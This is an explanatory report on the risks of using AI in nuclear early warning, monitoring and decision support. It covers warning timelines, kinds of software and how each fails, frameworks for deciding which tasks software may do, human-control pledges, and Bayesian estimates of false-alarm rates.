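# Risks of AI in nuclear warning, monitoring and decision support

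## What AI does in nuclear warning, monitoring and decision support

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each must be able to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its forces. The sensors, networks, people and procedures that do this make up nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. NC3 has used computers since the Cold War. Over the past decade, software that learns from data has become good at recognising objects in images, merging the output of many sensors and answering questions in ordinary language, and governments have started to consider it for nuclear work. All nine nuclear-armed states have shown interest in using such AI in their armed forces, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), but that is still some way short of using it in a missile warning centre.

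Most interest in using AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) concerns early warning and decision support. An early warning system consists of the satellites, radars and processing centres that detect and assess missile launches. Decision support software sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options, and leaves the decision to a person. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect AI to play its main roles in these two areas, with updating target lists as a secondary use.

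More is public about the American nuclear command system than about most others. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count over 250 components, including infrared satellites, telephone lines and airborne command posts. The Pentagon groups NC3's work into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them. Engineers and officers added the parts piecemeal over decades rather than designing the system as a whole.

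Cortino and Murphy also describe the "always/never" requirement that the system has to meet. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch that the President orders, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the President's authority. On a strict reading, this requirement does not cover errors in warning software. If a President orders a launch because of a false alarm, the order is still genuine, and crews who obey it break neither half of the rule.

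### One warning, minute by minute

Bruce Blair worked out a timeline of how a warning would travel from sensor to President. The Japan Times (2017) describes him as a Princeton specialist on nuclear disarmament and a former launch control officer for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The table follows Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). NORAD is the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and STRATCOM is US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces.

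| Minutes after a Russian launch | What happens, on Blair's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume and sends the data to warning teams at NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon |
| 4 | The NORAD and STRATCOM teams report their confidence in a nuclear missile threat to North America: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the President and dial advisers into a conference |
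| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the President on the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends one |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; the teams confirm the attack and computers update the likely targets |
| 10 to 17 | The President hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17 to 17.5 | The President names an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
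| 18 to 22 | The Pentagon war room sends the order; crews check that it is authentic and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The people who first assess the data have about three minutes to decide whether a heat source is a missile, whether it is heading for North America, and how confident they are in those judgments.

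Dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles must confirm an attack, should protect against a mistake at this point. The satellite detects heat from a burning motor and the radar detects an echo from a solid object, so something that deceives one will usually not deceive the other. Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* describes how STRATCOM uses the rule to set the threat level for a possible launch seen from space and to decide who must be told.

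By Blair's timings, the President has joined the call and heard the options before the radars report anything. So for roughly the first ten minutes of a Russian ICBM attack, the whole process depends on one kind of sensor and whatever software processes its data. False alarms can also reach the conference stage. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

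The second sensor is valuable because it is independent of the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor gives a false track on one occasion in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together on one occasion in a million. If one cause can produce both errors, that rate can rise towards one in a thousand. Data fusion, which merges several sensors' output into one picture, therefore needs care. A fusion program can help officers reject a false track, and Saltini and colleagues expect it to reduce false positives, or alarms when there is no attack. But if officers see only the merged picture, one fault in the program can make both confirmations unreliable. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* raises this concern about China, where interest in fusing different sensors, and optimism that AI can tell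 real alarms from false ones, may undermine any practice of dual phenomenology.

The table gives the President seven or eight minutes between the briefing and the order. Two years earlier, Blair had told The Japan Times that it would be ten at most. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives 18 to 28 minutes as the maximum for the command system and the President together. It seems to have subtracted the time needed to launch, two minutes for ICBMs or twelve for submarine missiles, from a flight time of just under thirty minutes. Blair's seventeen minutes from launch to decision is close to the lower end of that range, so the estimates agree fairly well. They are still estimates, however. Blair cites no documents for his timings, and he describes one scenario in one country. Newer weapons would probably reduce warning time further. Cortino and Murphy expect hypersonic glide missiles to shorten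 the time for a decision and to be harder to track, and Blair thinks that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would likely escape detection for their whole flight. An attack that raises no alarm is a false negative, and better analysis of satellite data cannot prevent one if the satellites recorded nothing.

The timeline also limits the argument that AI will give leaders more time. Faster processing could shorten the first four minutes, and a better display might shorten the briefing, but radar confirmation will not come any sooner because the missile first has to climb into the radar's view. Software that speeds up only the early steps would bring the President to the decision sooner, still with evidence from only one sensor. The time saved is useful if people spend it waiting for the second sensor.

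### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and language models

"AI" in this field covers three quite different kinds of software, and they go wrong in different ways.

The oldest kind of AI follows fixed rules that programmers write in advance. A hypothetical launch-detection program might raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a certain brightness, lasts longer than a certain number of seconds and moves along a path that fits a known missile. SIPRI describes such systems as predictable and transparent, since every output can be traced to a rule. They fail when something happens that the programmers did not foresee, such as a natural event that meets all three conditions or a new missile that meets only two. SIPRI notes that the rules need continual and extensive updating for this reason. The same input gives the same wrong answer each time, so engineers can find the faulty rule and change it.

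A trained classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as "missile launcher" and "lorry" in a satellite image, using patterns learned from data rather than rules written by people. Developers usually assemble a large set of examples labelled with the right answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match those answers. The finished model then applies the same parameters to new images. Most current classifiers use deep learning, in which many layers of simple calculations detect patterns too intricate for a person to specify. This makes them effective on images and signals, but it also means there is no readable rule to inspect after an error.

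Classifiers tend to fail when the inputs in use differ from the training data, a difference called distribution shift. Snow cover or a new sensor may be enough to cause this. The model still returns a category, often with a high confidence score. The problem is worse for nuclear warning because no state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so no sensor has recorded one. Developers would have to rely on test flights, space launches, conventional missile attacks and simulations, and nobody can check in advance whether these resemble the real event closely enough. SIPRI lists the lack of good data, unreliable output and exposure to cyberattack among the factors that could slow the adoption of AI in the nuclear domain.

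Large language models (LLMs) answer questions and can plan or advise in ordinary language. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, then adjust them on smaller collections for particular jobs. An LLM could summarise intelligence reports or draft options for a commander. LLMs typically fail by producing fluent but false statements, which practitioners call hallucinations. Connecting the model to a store of documents reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Answers can also change with the wording of a question, and because most LLMs choose their words partly at random, the same question may get a different answer each time. SIPRI points out that adjusting a model takes far less data than training it did, and that its capabilities can therefore change at low cost. Test results obtained before such an adjustment may not hold afterwards.

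One product can contain all three, and descriptions are often imprecise. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) say expert systems are well suited to nuclear command because they are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. But a few lines earlier they write that these systems improve with experience. A program that keeps learning while in use will not keep giving the same output for the same input. Anyone assessing a system has to ask what method each component uses, because the label for the whole system doesn't provide that information.

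### What is documented about present use

The best-supported claim, and the least novel, is that missile early warning relies on rule-based software to identify launches and trajectories, and passes the results to human operators, who validate them. SIPRI reports this, citing a 2023 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. Mishra and Reiner also report it, but they cite SIPRI, so the two count as one source.

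Mishra and Reiner write that NORAD's Pathfinder fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a common picture. The data previously stayed in separate systems, and they say combining it lets operators assess threats faster. Their source is a March 2021 news article, which is decent evidence that NORAD had such a tool five years ago. It doesn't establish which threats Pathfinder helps assess today, or whether its output affects the confidence report at minute four. Much of what Mishra and Reiner write about other uses has even weaker support. For example, they state as current fact that expert systems in nuclear command infrastructure have shortened decision times, but give no source.

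The main text on official intentions is STRATCOM's posture statement of March 2025. In it, the commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a person in the loop for the critical steps. According to Saltini and colleagues, it was the first of these annual statements with a section on AI and NC3. Cotton also said that the command needed data scientists, and he spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear architecture, so much of the adoption evidently still lay ahead.

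Saltini and colleagues nevertheless think it highly likely that integration is already under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. This is weak evidence, because the laboratories do research and look after the stockpile, and a scientist trying out a language model at Los Alamos doesn't show that the warning teams at NORAD are using one.

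The widest survey is Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (SIPRI, February 2026). She reviewed official documents, then technical, media and industry reports. She found that the United States publishes by far the most on AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second. Indian officials mostly avoid the subject. For example, a 2022 Defence Ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear".

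Few entries in Saalman's survey establish that a trained model is in use in a nuclear warning chain, and she says that information on the exact nature of the AI is not always available. The US Air Force's Nuclear Weapons Center lists a potential for AI in its NC3 terminals and in the President's conferencing system. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic missiles, and a Chinese state company began work in 2015 on deep learning to recognise targets from several radars. In India, the indications mostly concern missile production and aircraft. The survey leaves out Russia, where SIPRI found little information beyond signs of interest in AI for air and missile defence.

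Scharre and Depp (2026), however, said in an interview with *War on the Rocks* that nuclear AI is one of many concerns at the Pentagon and is "clearly taking a back seat". Some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is focused on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It has already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

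The two assessments can be reconciled. Most NC3 systems serve conventional as well as nuclear missions, as Saltini and colleagues explain, and the same leaders receive the same intelligence in both cases. An AI tool that the Pentagon buys to analyse intelligence for conventional war could therefore shape a President's understanding of a nuclear crisis, even if no one has classed it as nuclear AI. If so, AI seems more likely to influence nuclear decisions this way than through a project to analyse infrared satellite data with a neural network, and a review limited to equipment labelled as nuclear would miss such tools.

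Monitoring is separate from warning and works on a slower timescale. It aims to detect undeclared nuclear work, check that material stays where it should, or keep a plant running safely. The best-known example is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses inspections and monitoring to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Saalman reports that the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile uses AI to detect and characterise illicit nuclear activity abroad from large, varied datasets. Chinese sources discuss AI for maintenance, monitoring, simulation and safety in nuclear plants, though usually in general terms, and a 2018 Tsinghua University report suggested that AI could help verify disarmament. A false alarm in monitoring leads to a further inspection or a shutdown, and people normally have time to check it.

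### What the public record leaves open, and an order for the checks

Secrecy explains most of the gaps. SIPRI calls the available information on plans and practices for nuclear AI "severely limited" and looks to the wider defence sector for clues. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, says that how each country is integrating AI into its military is a well-kept secret. His fellow guest Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, argues that AI has to be used throughout NC3, including early warning, except in the decision to use weapons. This is an informed view of what should happen, but not evidence of what operators use now.

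These accounts describe the warning chain fairly well for the United States and much less well for the other countries, but none gives an error rate for a warning system in service or describes the training data, alarm thresholds or acceptance test results. Statements about how AI behaves inside NC3 therefore rest mostly on inference from simulations or from other fields where people have measured the same kinds of software, and their reliability depends on how closely those settings resemble NC3.

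A person who has to judge whether a particular system is fit for use may have access to the missing figures, or at least the standing to demand them. The questions are best taken in an order where a bad answer early on saves the trouble of asking the rest:

1. Should software do this task at all?
2. How often will it be wrong, given how rarely the event it looks for occurs?
3. Can an adversary deceive it on purpose?
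4. Can the people who receive its output understand it well enough to dispute it?
5. Do those people in fact catch its mistakes, with the minutes they have?
6. How much of this can testing establish before the system enters service?
7. Which protective measures will still be working years later, after the software, the staff and the threats have changed?

Language models that advise in a crisis raise extra problems under several of these headings because they produce arguments rather than instrument readings. The same questions apply to AI used in inspections and nuclear plants, but there is more time to answer them, and wrong answers have different consequences.

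## Deciding which nuclear tasks AI may do

Some nuclear tasks are unsuitable for AI however well the software performs, because one wrong output could do damage that nobody would have time to prevent. It makes sense to identify these tasks before measuring error rates or paying for tests. Suitability should be judged by task rather than by software, where a task is a particular output that goes to particular people who will act on it. The same image classifier could count lorries at a depot for an annual report, or alert a duty officer that mobile missile launchers have left their garrison.

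### Five questions about each task

Assessors can sort a proposed use by answering five questions:

1. What happens after a false positive?
2. What happens after a false negative?
3. How long do the people who receive the output have to check it?
4. Can they check it against a source that does not depend on the same software or data?
5. Can they undo the step that follows?

The answers should cover the worst plausible case. One way to find it is to assume the software gives its most harmful output at the worst moment, then trace who receives that output, what they are ordered to do, and who would notice the mistake. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, proposes a worst-case threshold under which a failure of AI should never result in catastrophic consequences.

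The answers lead to one of four decisions:

- If people can repair either error and have time to do it, allow the task after ordinary engineering tests.
- If an error could be grave but an independent source will arrive before anyone has to act, allow the software as an addition to existing equipment. It may draw attention to something, but it may not cancel another system's alarm, and crews must be able to work without it.
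- If an error could be grave and no independent source will arrive in time, refuse the task in that form. It may become acceptable after a change, such as moving it from a crisis to peacetime planning.
- If the software itself would take a step that nobody can undo, leave that step to people, whatever the software's accuracy.

The ban on cancelling alarms ensures that software never hides an attack the old equipment would have caught, but it also prevents the software from reducing false alarms, which is one of the main reasons for wanting AI in early warning. A command that wants fewer false alarms has to let the software lower officers' confidence in an alarm, and should then treat false negatives as the principal danger.

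### Four tasks

| Task | False positive | False negative | Time to check | Independent source | Can people undo it? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive maintenance | A needless repair | A breakdown | Days or weeks | A technician's inspection | Yes | Allow |
| Launch detection | Warning of an attack that is not happening | Lost minutes, or no warning | About three minutes before the first report | Radar, after about ten minutes, for ballistic missiles | Only until missiles leave | Allow as an addition |
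| Fusing intelligence | A picture of attack preparations that do not exist | Real preparations go unnoticed | Hours or days, less in a crisis | Only if analysts keep a source separate | Partly | Allow as an addition, with one source kept out |
| Proposing responses | Advice to strike without cause | The best option is missing | Minutes | Other advisers, but no instrument | The advice, yes; a missile launch, no | Refuse in a crisis; consider for planning |

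Predictive maintenance software estimates from temperatures, vibrations or fault logs when a part will fail. This is the easiest of the four tasks to accept, but two management decisions could change that. One model might flag the same component at several radar stations, and if managers shut them all down for repairs in the same week, an otherwise harmless false positive would create a gap in warning. Managers might also cut routine inspections because the model finds so few faults, which would remove an independent source of information about faults. Permission to use the software should therefore include a limit on how many stations may be out of service at once, and routine inspections should continue.

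For launch detection, the chance of catching an error depends on the weapon and the country. Radar can confirm a ballistic missile, but there may be no second source to confirm a stealthy cruise missile fired from near the coast. In a June 2025 paper on military AI and escalation, SIPRI points out that Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. China and India would therefore have more time to correct a false alarm.

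Data fusion can leave analysts with no independent source to check its output against, because the program may already have absorbed every sensor and report they would use. Experts noticed this problem in tabletop exercises at the European Leadership Network (ELN), a pan-European network of leaders working on security. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reports that they stressed the value of separate warning systems that do not all rely on the same AI data sources. Many also preferred traditional systems to AI for both data analysis and early warning. Their preference is evidence of what specialists trust, but it doesn't show which system would have been right. Fused intelligence is also hard to correct, because by the time analysts withdraw an assessment, other offices may have copied it into their own.

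When an AI system recommends a response, the nearest equivalent of a false positive is advice to strike without good reason. The nearest equivalent of a false negative is a list of options that omits the best one, which may be to wait. Radar can't confirm that a recommendation is sound, because that depends partly on what the adversary intends. SIPRI contrasts predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which follows from physics, with inferring thoughts from actions, where predictive software may fail. Planners could spend months in peacetime checking options that a program had drafted, but a President with seven or eight minutes between briefing and order could not.

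### The European Leadership Network's framework and moratorium

Saltini developed a more detailed framework for the ELN, with funding from the US State Department. It is based on both a model's properties and where the model would be used. She intended it for the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

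Saltini considers five technical properties of a model: whether people can understand how it reaches its output, how widely it adapts to different tasks, how well it performs, how it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability covers hallucinations, cybersecurity and alignment (how far the model follows human values and stays under human control).

For the place of use, she sets four levels of impact:

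- Low: monitoring the health of equipment, choosing communication paths, and training.
- Moderate: analysing sensor data, cyber defence, and logistics.
- High: suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying preparations for a launch, and identifying targets.
- Very high: retaliating autonomously.

She then adds three degrees of autonomy. Light automation handles one task, a semi-autonomous system leaves crucial decisions to people, and a fully autonomous system operates without people.

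The technical side of this framework distinguishes a fixed rule from an LLM, which the five questions don't. But the levels of impact can mislead. Launch detection is a form of sensor data analysis, so an assessor who goes by that label would rate its impact as moderate, even though an error could give a President a false attack warning. Saltini also gives no weights or scores. She offers the framework as a basis for a scoring system that states would have to develop, and until they do, two careful assessors could rate the same product differently. Her 2025 paper improves her approach by adding redundancy (backup systems that keep working if the AI fails) to the factors that determine risk. This brings it closer to the question about independent sources.

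Saltini proposes a moratorium that would keep LLMs and other foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) out of the NC3 areas with the highest integration risk. Elsewhere in the same report, she calls for a moratorium on integrating them into NC3 systems, without limiting it to those areas. The narrower version would probably allow an LLM to help with cyber defence, which she rates as moderate risk, but the broader one would not.

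The moratorium would last until the models become "entirely interpretable" and states have solved their technological risks. In 2025 Saltini wrote that no technique can make a large, complex model interpretable without some loss of performance. Her condition thus amounts to an indefinite ban. That may be the right policy for crisis advice, but it would be more candid to call it a ban. For other tasks, it would be more useful to set a condition that engineers could meet, such as showing that crews detect and survive every failure the testers can produce.

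The moratorium would also be hard to verify. Saltini acknowledges that there is no simple way to check even a promise that people will have the final say, and inspectors would find it at least as hard to learn which models run on another state's classified computers. A government could still adopt the moratorium alone, because much of the benefit comes from avoiding its own mistakes.

### The case for adoption and the case for restriction

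Supporters of adoption can point to errors the present system already makes. In 1979 officers held a threat conference over a single space object, which a trained model might have recognised sooner. Saltini reports that specialists hope AI will speed up the vetting of possible launches before officers inform leaders, distinguish better between kinds of attack, and reduce mistakes from fatigue or bias. As sensors produce more data and missiles become faster, human crews alone may not keep up. On this view, refusing AI also carries a risk, because the state continues to rely on equipment and people known to fail.

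Saltini recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union automated parts of early warning during the Cold War to give officials more time to deliberate. Both soon learned that the automation was prone to false alarms and that people had to verify its results. Supporters of AI can fairly reply that these were older, rule-based programs.

Cyber defence is probably the least controversial benefit, because software can monitor a network for intruders without handling the warning data. Cutting off a suspicious connection is much riskier than flagging it, however, since a false positive could isolate a command post during a crisis. Under the five questions, software could flag suspicious connections, but an operator would normally decide whether to cut them off.

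The main argument for restriction is that it is hard to put a limit on how bad the worst error could be. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that a mistake in one model could spread through connected systems, and that several models together could behave in ways nobody programmed. Shanahan is not an opponent of military AI. He is a retired US lieutenant general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI. But he thinks that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that few fields offer a better case for the precautionary principle. There is also a diplomatic argument for restriction, which is that a rival may become quicker to act if it believes a state has reduced human oversight, whether or not it has.

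The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific work, and supporters of adoption generally leave the launch decision to people. They disagree about early warning and crisis advice, where supporters focus on whether AI would reduce the system's mistakes and opponents focus on whether anyone could contain its worst mistake. Both can be right about the same product, because a classifier might remove most routine false alarms and still misread an event that nobody had imagined.

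Supporters assume that leaders will use the time AI saves to deliberate, while critics expect the whole process to speed up. Exercises could test this by giving some teams faster processing and recording whether they wait for the radar or brief the President earlier. For launch detection, a command could also run the new software beside the old system for several years, with no output reaching the duty officers, and compare the results. This would give supporters the comparison they need at little risk. Crisis advice cannot be tested this way because nobody can establish afterwards what the best response to a nuclear attack would have been, so the argument for restricting AI is much stronger for that task.

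### What governments have promised about human control

Governments have promised to keep people in control, but their promises differ in what they cover. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the U.S. Congress's annual defence authorisation act, sets a policy for the United States. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) addresses all states with nuclear weapons.

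| Date | Who | Human control over what | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | France, the UK and the US | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Information as well as launch |
| September 2024 | States supporting the blueprint of a summit on responsible military AI, among them France, Pakistan, the UK and the US | The same words | The same |
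| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision alone |
| December 2024 | US Congress | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out an order |
| 2025 | China | "relevant weapon systems" | Weapons in general, with no mention of nuclear ones |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | All of NC3 |

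Section 1638 is weaker than its supporters suggest. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures final authorisation remains firmly under human control. Congress wrote that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", meaning American precautions around nuclear weapons rather than IAEA inspections. The section protects the principle of human action in executing the President's decision, but doesn't mention the quality of the information behind that decision. It contains no test, reporting duty or penalty. In a separate passage, which only expresses its opinion, Congress welcomes AI for strengthening the security of early warning networks. Encode reads the policy more loosely, as allowing AI in early warning itself. Congress passes a new defence authorisation act every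 year, so anyone who relies on section 1638 needs to check whether a later act has changed it.

The Biden–Xi statement is not binding either, but it was a real change for China. In 2023, as Saltini reported at the time, Chinese official sources stressed the human role in using weapon systems but did not directly address AI in nuclear ones. In 2025 Beijing returned to the broader phrase "relevant weapon systems", which covers more kinds of weapon but leaves China to decide which are relevant. This doesn't prove that China has withdrawn the 2024 commitment, because governments sometimes drop nuclear language for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Saltini reports that the United States removed a similar passage from its declaration on military AI in 2023. US officials said this was because supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons feared the passage would legitimise them.

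The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN lists six of the nine nuclear-armed states among the opponents: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against, so China must have abstained. The resolution is not binding, but in it the Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice.

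The votes show that the six opponents would not accept this text as a common standard, but not that they want machines to decide. The Assembly took note of existing French and British policy in the resolution that both countries opposed. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American objection to "creating a global governance regime", but the delegation was explaining its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general.

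Saltini urged the European Union to bring AI into the NPT's 2026 Review Conference. The conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press reported in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so the parties adopted no agreed commitment on AI.

### Information that a launch rule does not cover

Suppose a classifier identifies a launch, a fusion program combines the detection with reports of troop movements, and an LLM drafts the options. The President reads the result and orders a strike, and officers carry out the order by hand. This satisfies both the Biden–Xi statement and section 1638 because people made the decision and executed it, even though software supplied everything they knew about the attack.

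Shanahan worries that the focus on launch authority distracts from this problem and that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. In September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. That is hard to reconcile with General Cotton's testimony six months earlier, which Shanahan himself quotes. But his main argument doesn't depend on that claim, because he considers it "all but certain" that AI will be integrated indirectly, through neighbouring systems. Decision-makers might then not know that AI had shaped what they were reading.

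The promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States covers actions critical to "informing" a decision. Neither that promise nor the similar wording of 2024 specifies which actions are critical or how much human involvement is enough. Whether people actually exercise control is a separate question that has to be measured.

AI in conventional forces can also create nuclear risks, because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, as SIPRI points out, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If a state used AI to mount a cyberattack on such a satellite for conventional purposes, its opponent might believe that a nuclear attack had begun. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use would not prevent this.

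AI could also make nuclear forces easier to find. Better analysis of images and sonar might help a state track mobile launchers or submarines, which are supposed to survive a first strike so that they can retaliate. A state that fears losing these forces has a reason to use them early, even if its own command system contains no AI. SIPRI thinks this danger is greater for smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, and expects the key retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term. Its paper analyzes possible routes to escalation but doesn't estimate how likely each is. The link between conventional AI and nuclear forces is already more than theoretical. SIPRI cites several cases in which Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of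 2024 includes drones among the attacks that could justify nuclear use.

An assessor therefore has to start with the documents and displays that reach nuclear decision-makers and work backwards to every program that contributed to them, including those the armed forces bought for other purposes. It would help if analysts at least disclosed any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, as Shanahan recommends. Each office that later summarises the assessment has to keep the disclosure, or it will be lost before the President's briefing.

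### Automated retaliation

The Soviet Union came closest to automating the launch decision. According to public accounts, its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the crew lost contact with the leadership. The crew could then launch rockets that would broadcast orders to the surviving forces. On these accounts, Perimeter was semi-automatic because people still took the last step.

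The usual justification for automating nuclear launch is that a country could still retaliate after an attack has killed its leaders. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) examine another argument, that a threat may be more believable if a machine will carry it out, because the leader can't easily back down. They ran survey experiments with British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, using a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. The results gave some support to the idea that automated nuclear threats are more credible and can make the other side more willing to yield. However, people may behave differently in a real crisis than in a survey about an imaginary one, and Schwartz and Horowitz themselves consider such systems extremely dangerous. Automation makes a threat more credible only to the extent that the country making it gives up the ability to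 stop a launch after a false alarm.

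## Estimating how often a warning will be wrong

Once an assessor has allowed a classifier as an addition to launch detection, they need to estimate how often its warnings will be wrong. The developer will probably supply the share of real attacks the classifier should detect and the share of harmless events it mistakes for attacks. The probability that missiles are on their way when the alarm sounds depends on both figures and on the base rate, which is how often attacks occur. Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system can be wrong nearly every time it gives a warning.

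### From error rates to the chance that an alarm is real

Bayes' rule combines the three figures. Write A for an attack, W for a warning, and P(W | A) for the probability of a warning given an attack. For any one event, the probability of an attack that raises a warning is P(A) × P(W | A). The probability of a harmless event that raises one is P(not A) × P(W | not A). The chance that a warning is real is the share of all warnings that come from attacks:

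P(A | W) = P(A) × P(W | A) ÷ [P(A) × P(W | A) + P(not A) × P(W | not A)]

A hypothetical warning system assesses 100,000 events a year, including fires, space launches and missile tests. Its false positive rate is 1 in 10,000, so it raises about ten false alarms a year. If analysts expect one attack every 1,000 years and the system detects 99% of attacks, it will raise an average of 0.00099 true alarms a year. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 0.00099 divided by 10.00099, or about 1 in 10,000. A state that launched its missiles on this alarm alone would start a war by mistake after about five weeks, on average.

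An alarm from two sensors is far more likely to be real than an alarm from one if the sensors' errors are independent. If the second sensor has the same error rates as the first, it will wrongly confirm one in 10,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. At ten false alarms a year, that is one false double alarm in 1,000 years. Real attacks are about as frequent, so a double alarm has roughly a 50% chance of being real. Odds give the same result. Before any alarm, the odds of an attack are 1 to 100 million for each event. Each independent alarm multiplies them by 9,900, the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. One alarm brings the odds to about 1 to 10,000, and two bring them to about even.

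Ten false alarms a year is a plausible figure. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation for the Senate Armed Services Committee, reports that American officers held 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 more in the first half of 1980, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. In the same eighteen months, officers convened four Threat Assessment Conferences, which bring in more senior people. Nobody had ever convened the next level, a Missile Attack Conference, which includes the President. None of these events was an attack, so the American system produced about a hundred false alarms a year if the lowest-level conferences count as alarms, or fewer than three if only Threat Assessment Conferences do. A developer who quotes a false alarm rate has to specify which level of alert it covers.

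The base rate is the least certain number in the calculation because nobody can measure the frequency of something that has never happened. If attacks came once in 100 years, only about 0.1% of single alarms would be real, but about 91% of double alarms would be.

The base rate also changes in a crisis. If leaders came to believe there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack today, a single alarm would have a 3.5% chance of being real, and a double alarm from independent sensors would have a 99.7% chance. The increase comes entirely from a political judgement about the adversary, not from better sensors, and if that judgement is wrong, so is the 99.7%. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse at a time of serious tension with Moscow, or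 if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. A test would have given officers a real missile track alongside the false display.

### When two sensors make the same mistake

The 50% figure depends on the two sensors' false alarms being completely independent. If 1% of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second, then ten false alarms a year will produce a false double alarm about once every ten years. With an average of one attack in 1,000 years, only about 1% of double alarms would be real. The table repeats the calculation for other percentages of false alarms with a shared cause.

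| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that also deceive the second through a common cause | False double alarms in 1,000 years | Chance that a double alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | About 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 0.01% |

Even a tiny overlap between two sensors' errors removes most of the benefit of having the second sensor. The overlap is also hard to detect from experience. If one in a thousand false alarms came from an error shared by both sensors, a command with ten false alarms a year would see a shared error about once a century. Counting past alarms therefore can't establish that the sensors fail independently, and assessors have to look for common causes in the design.

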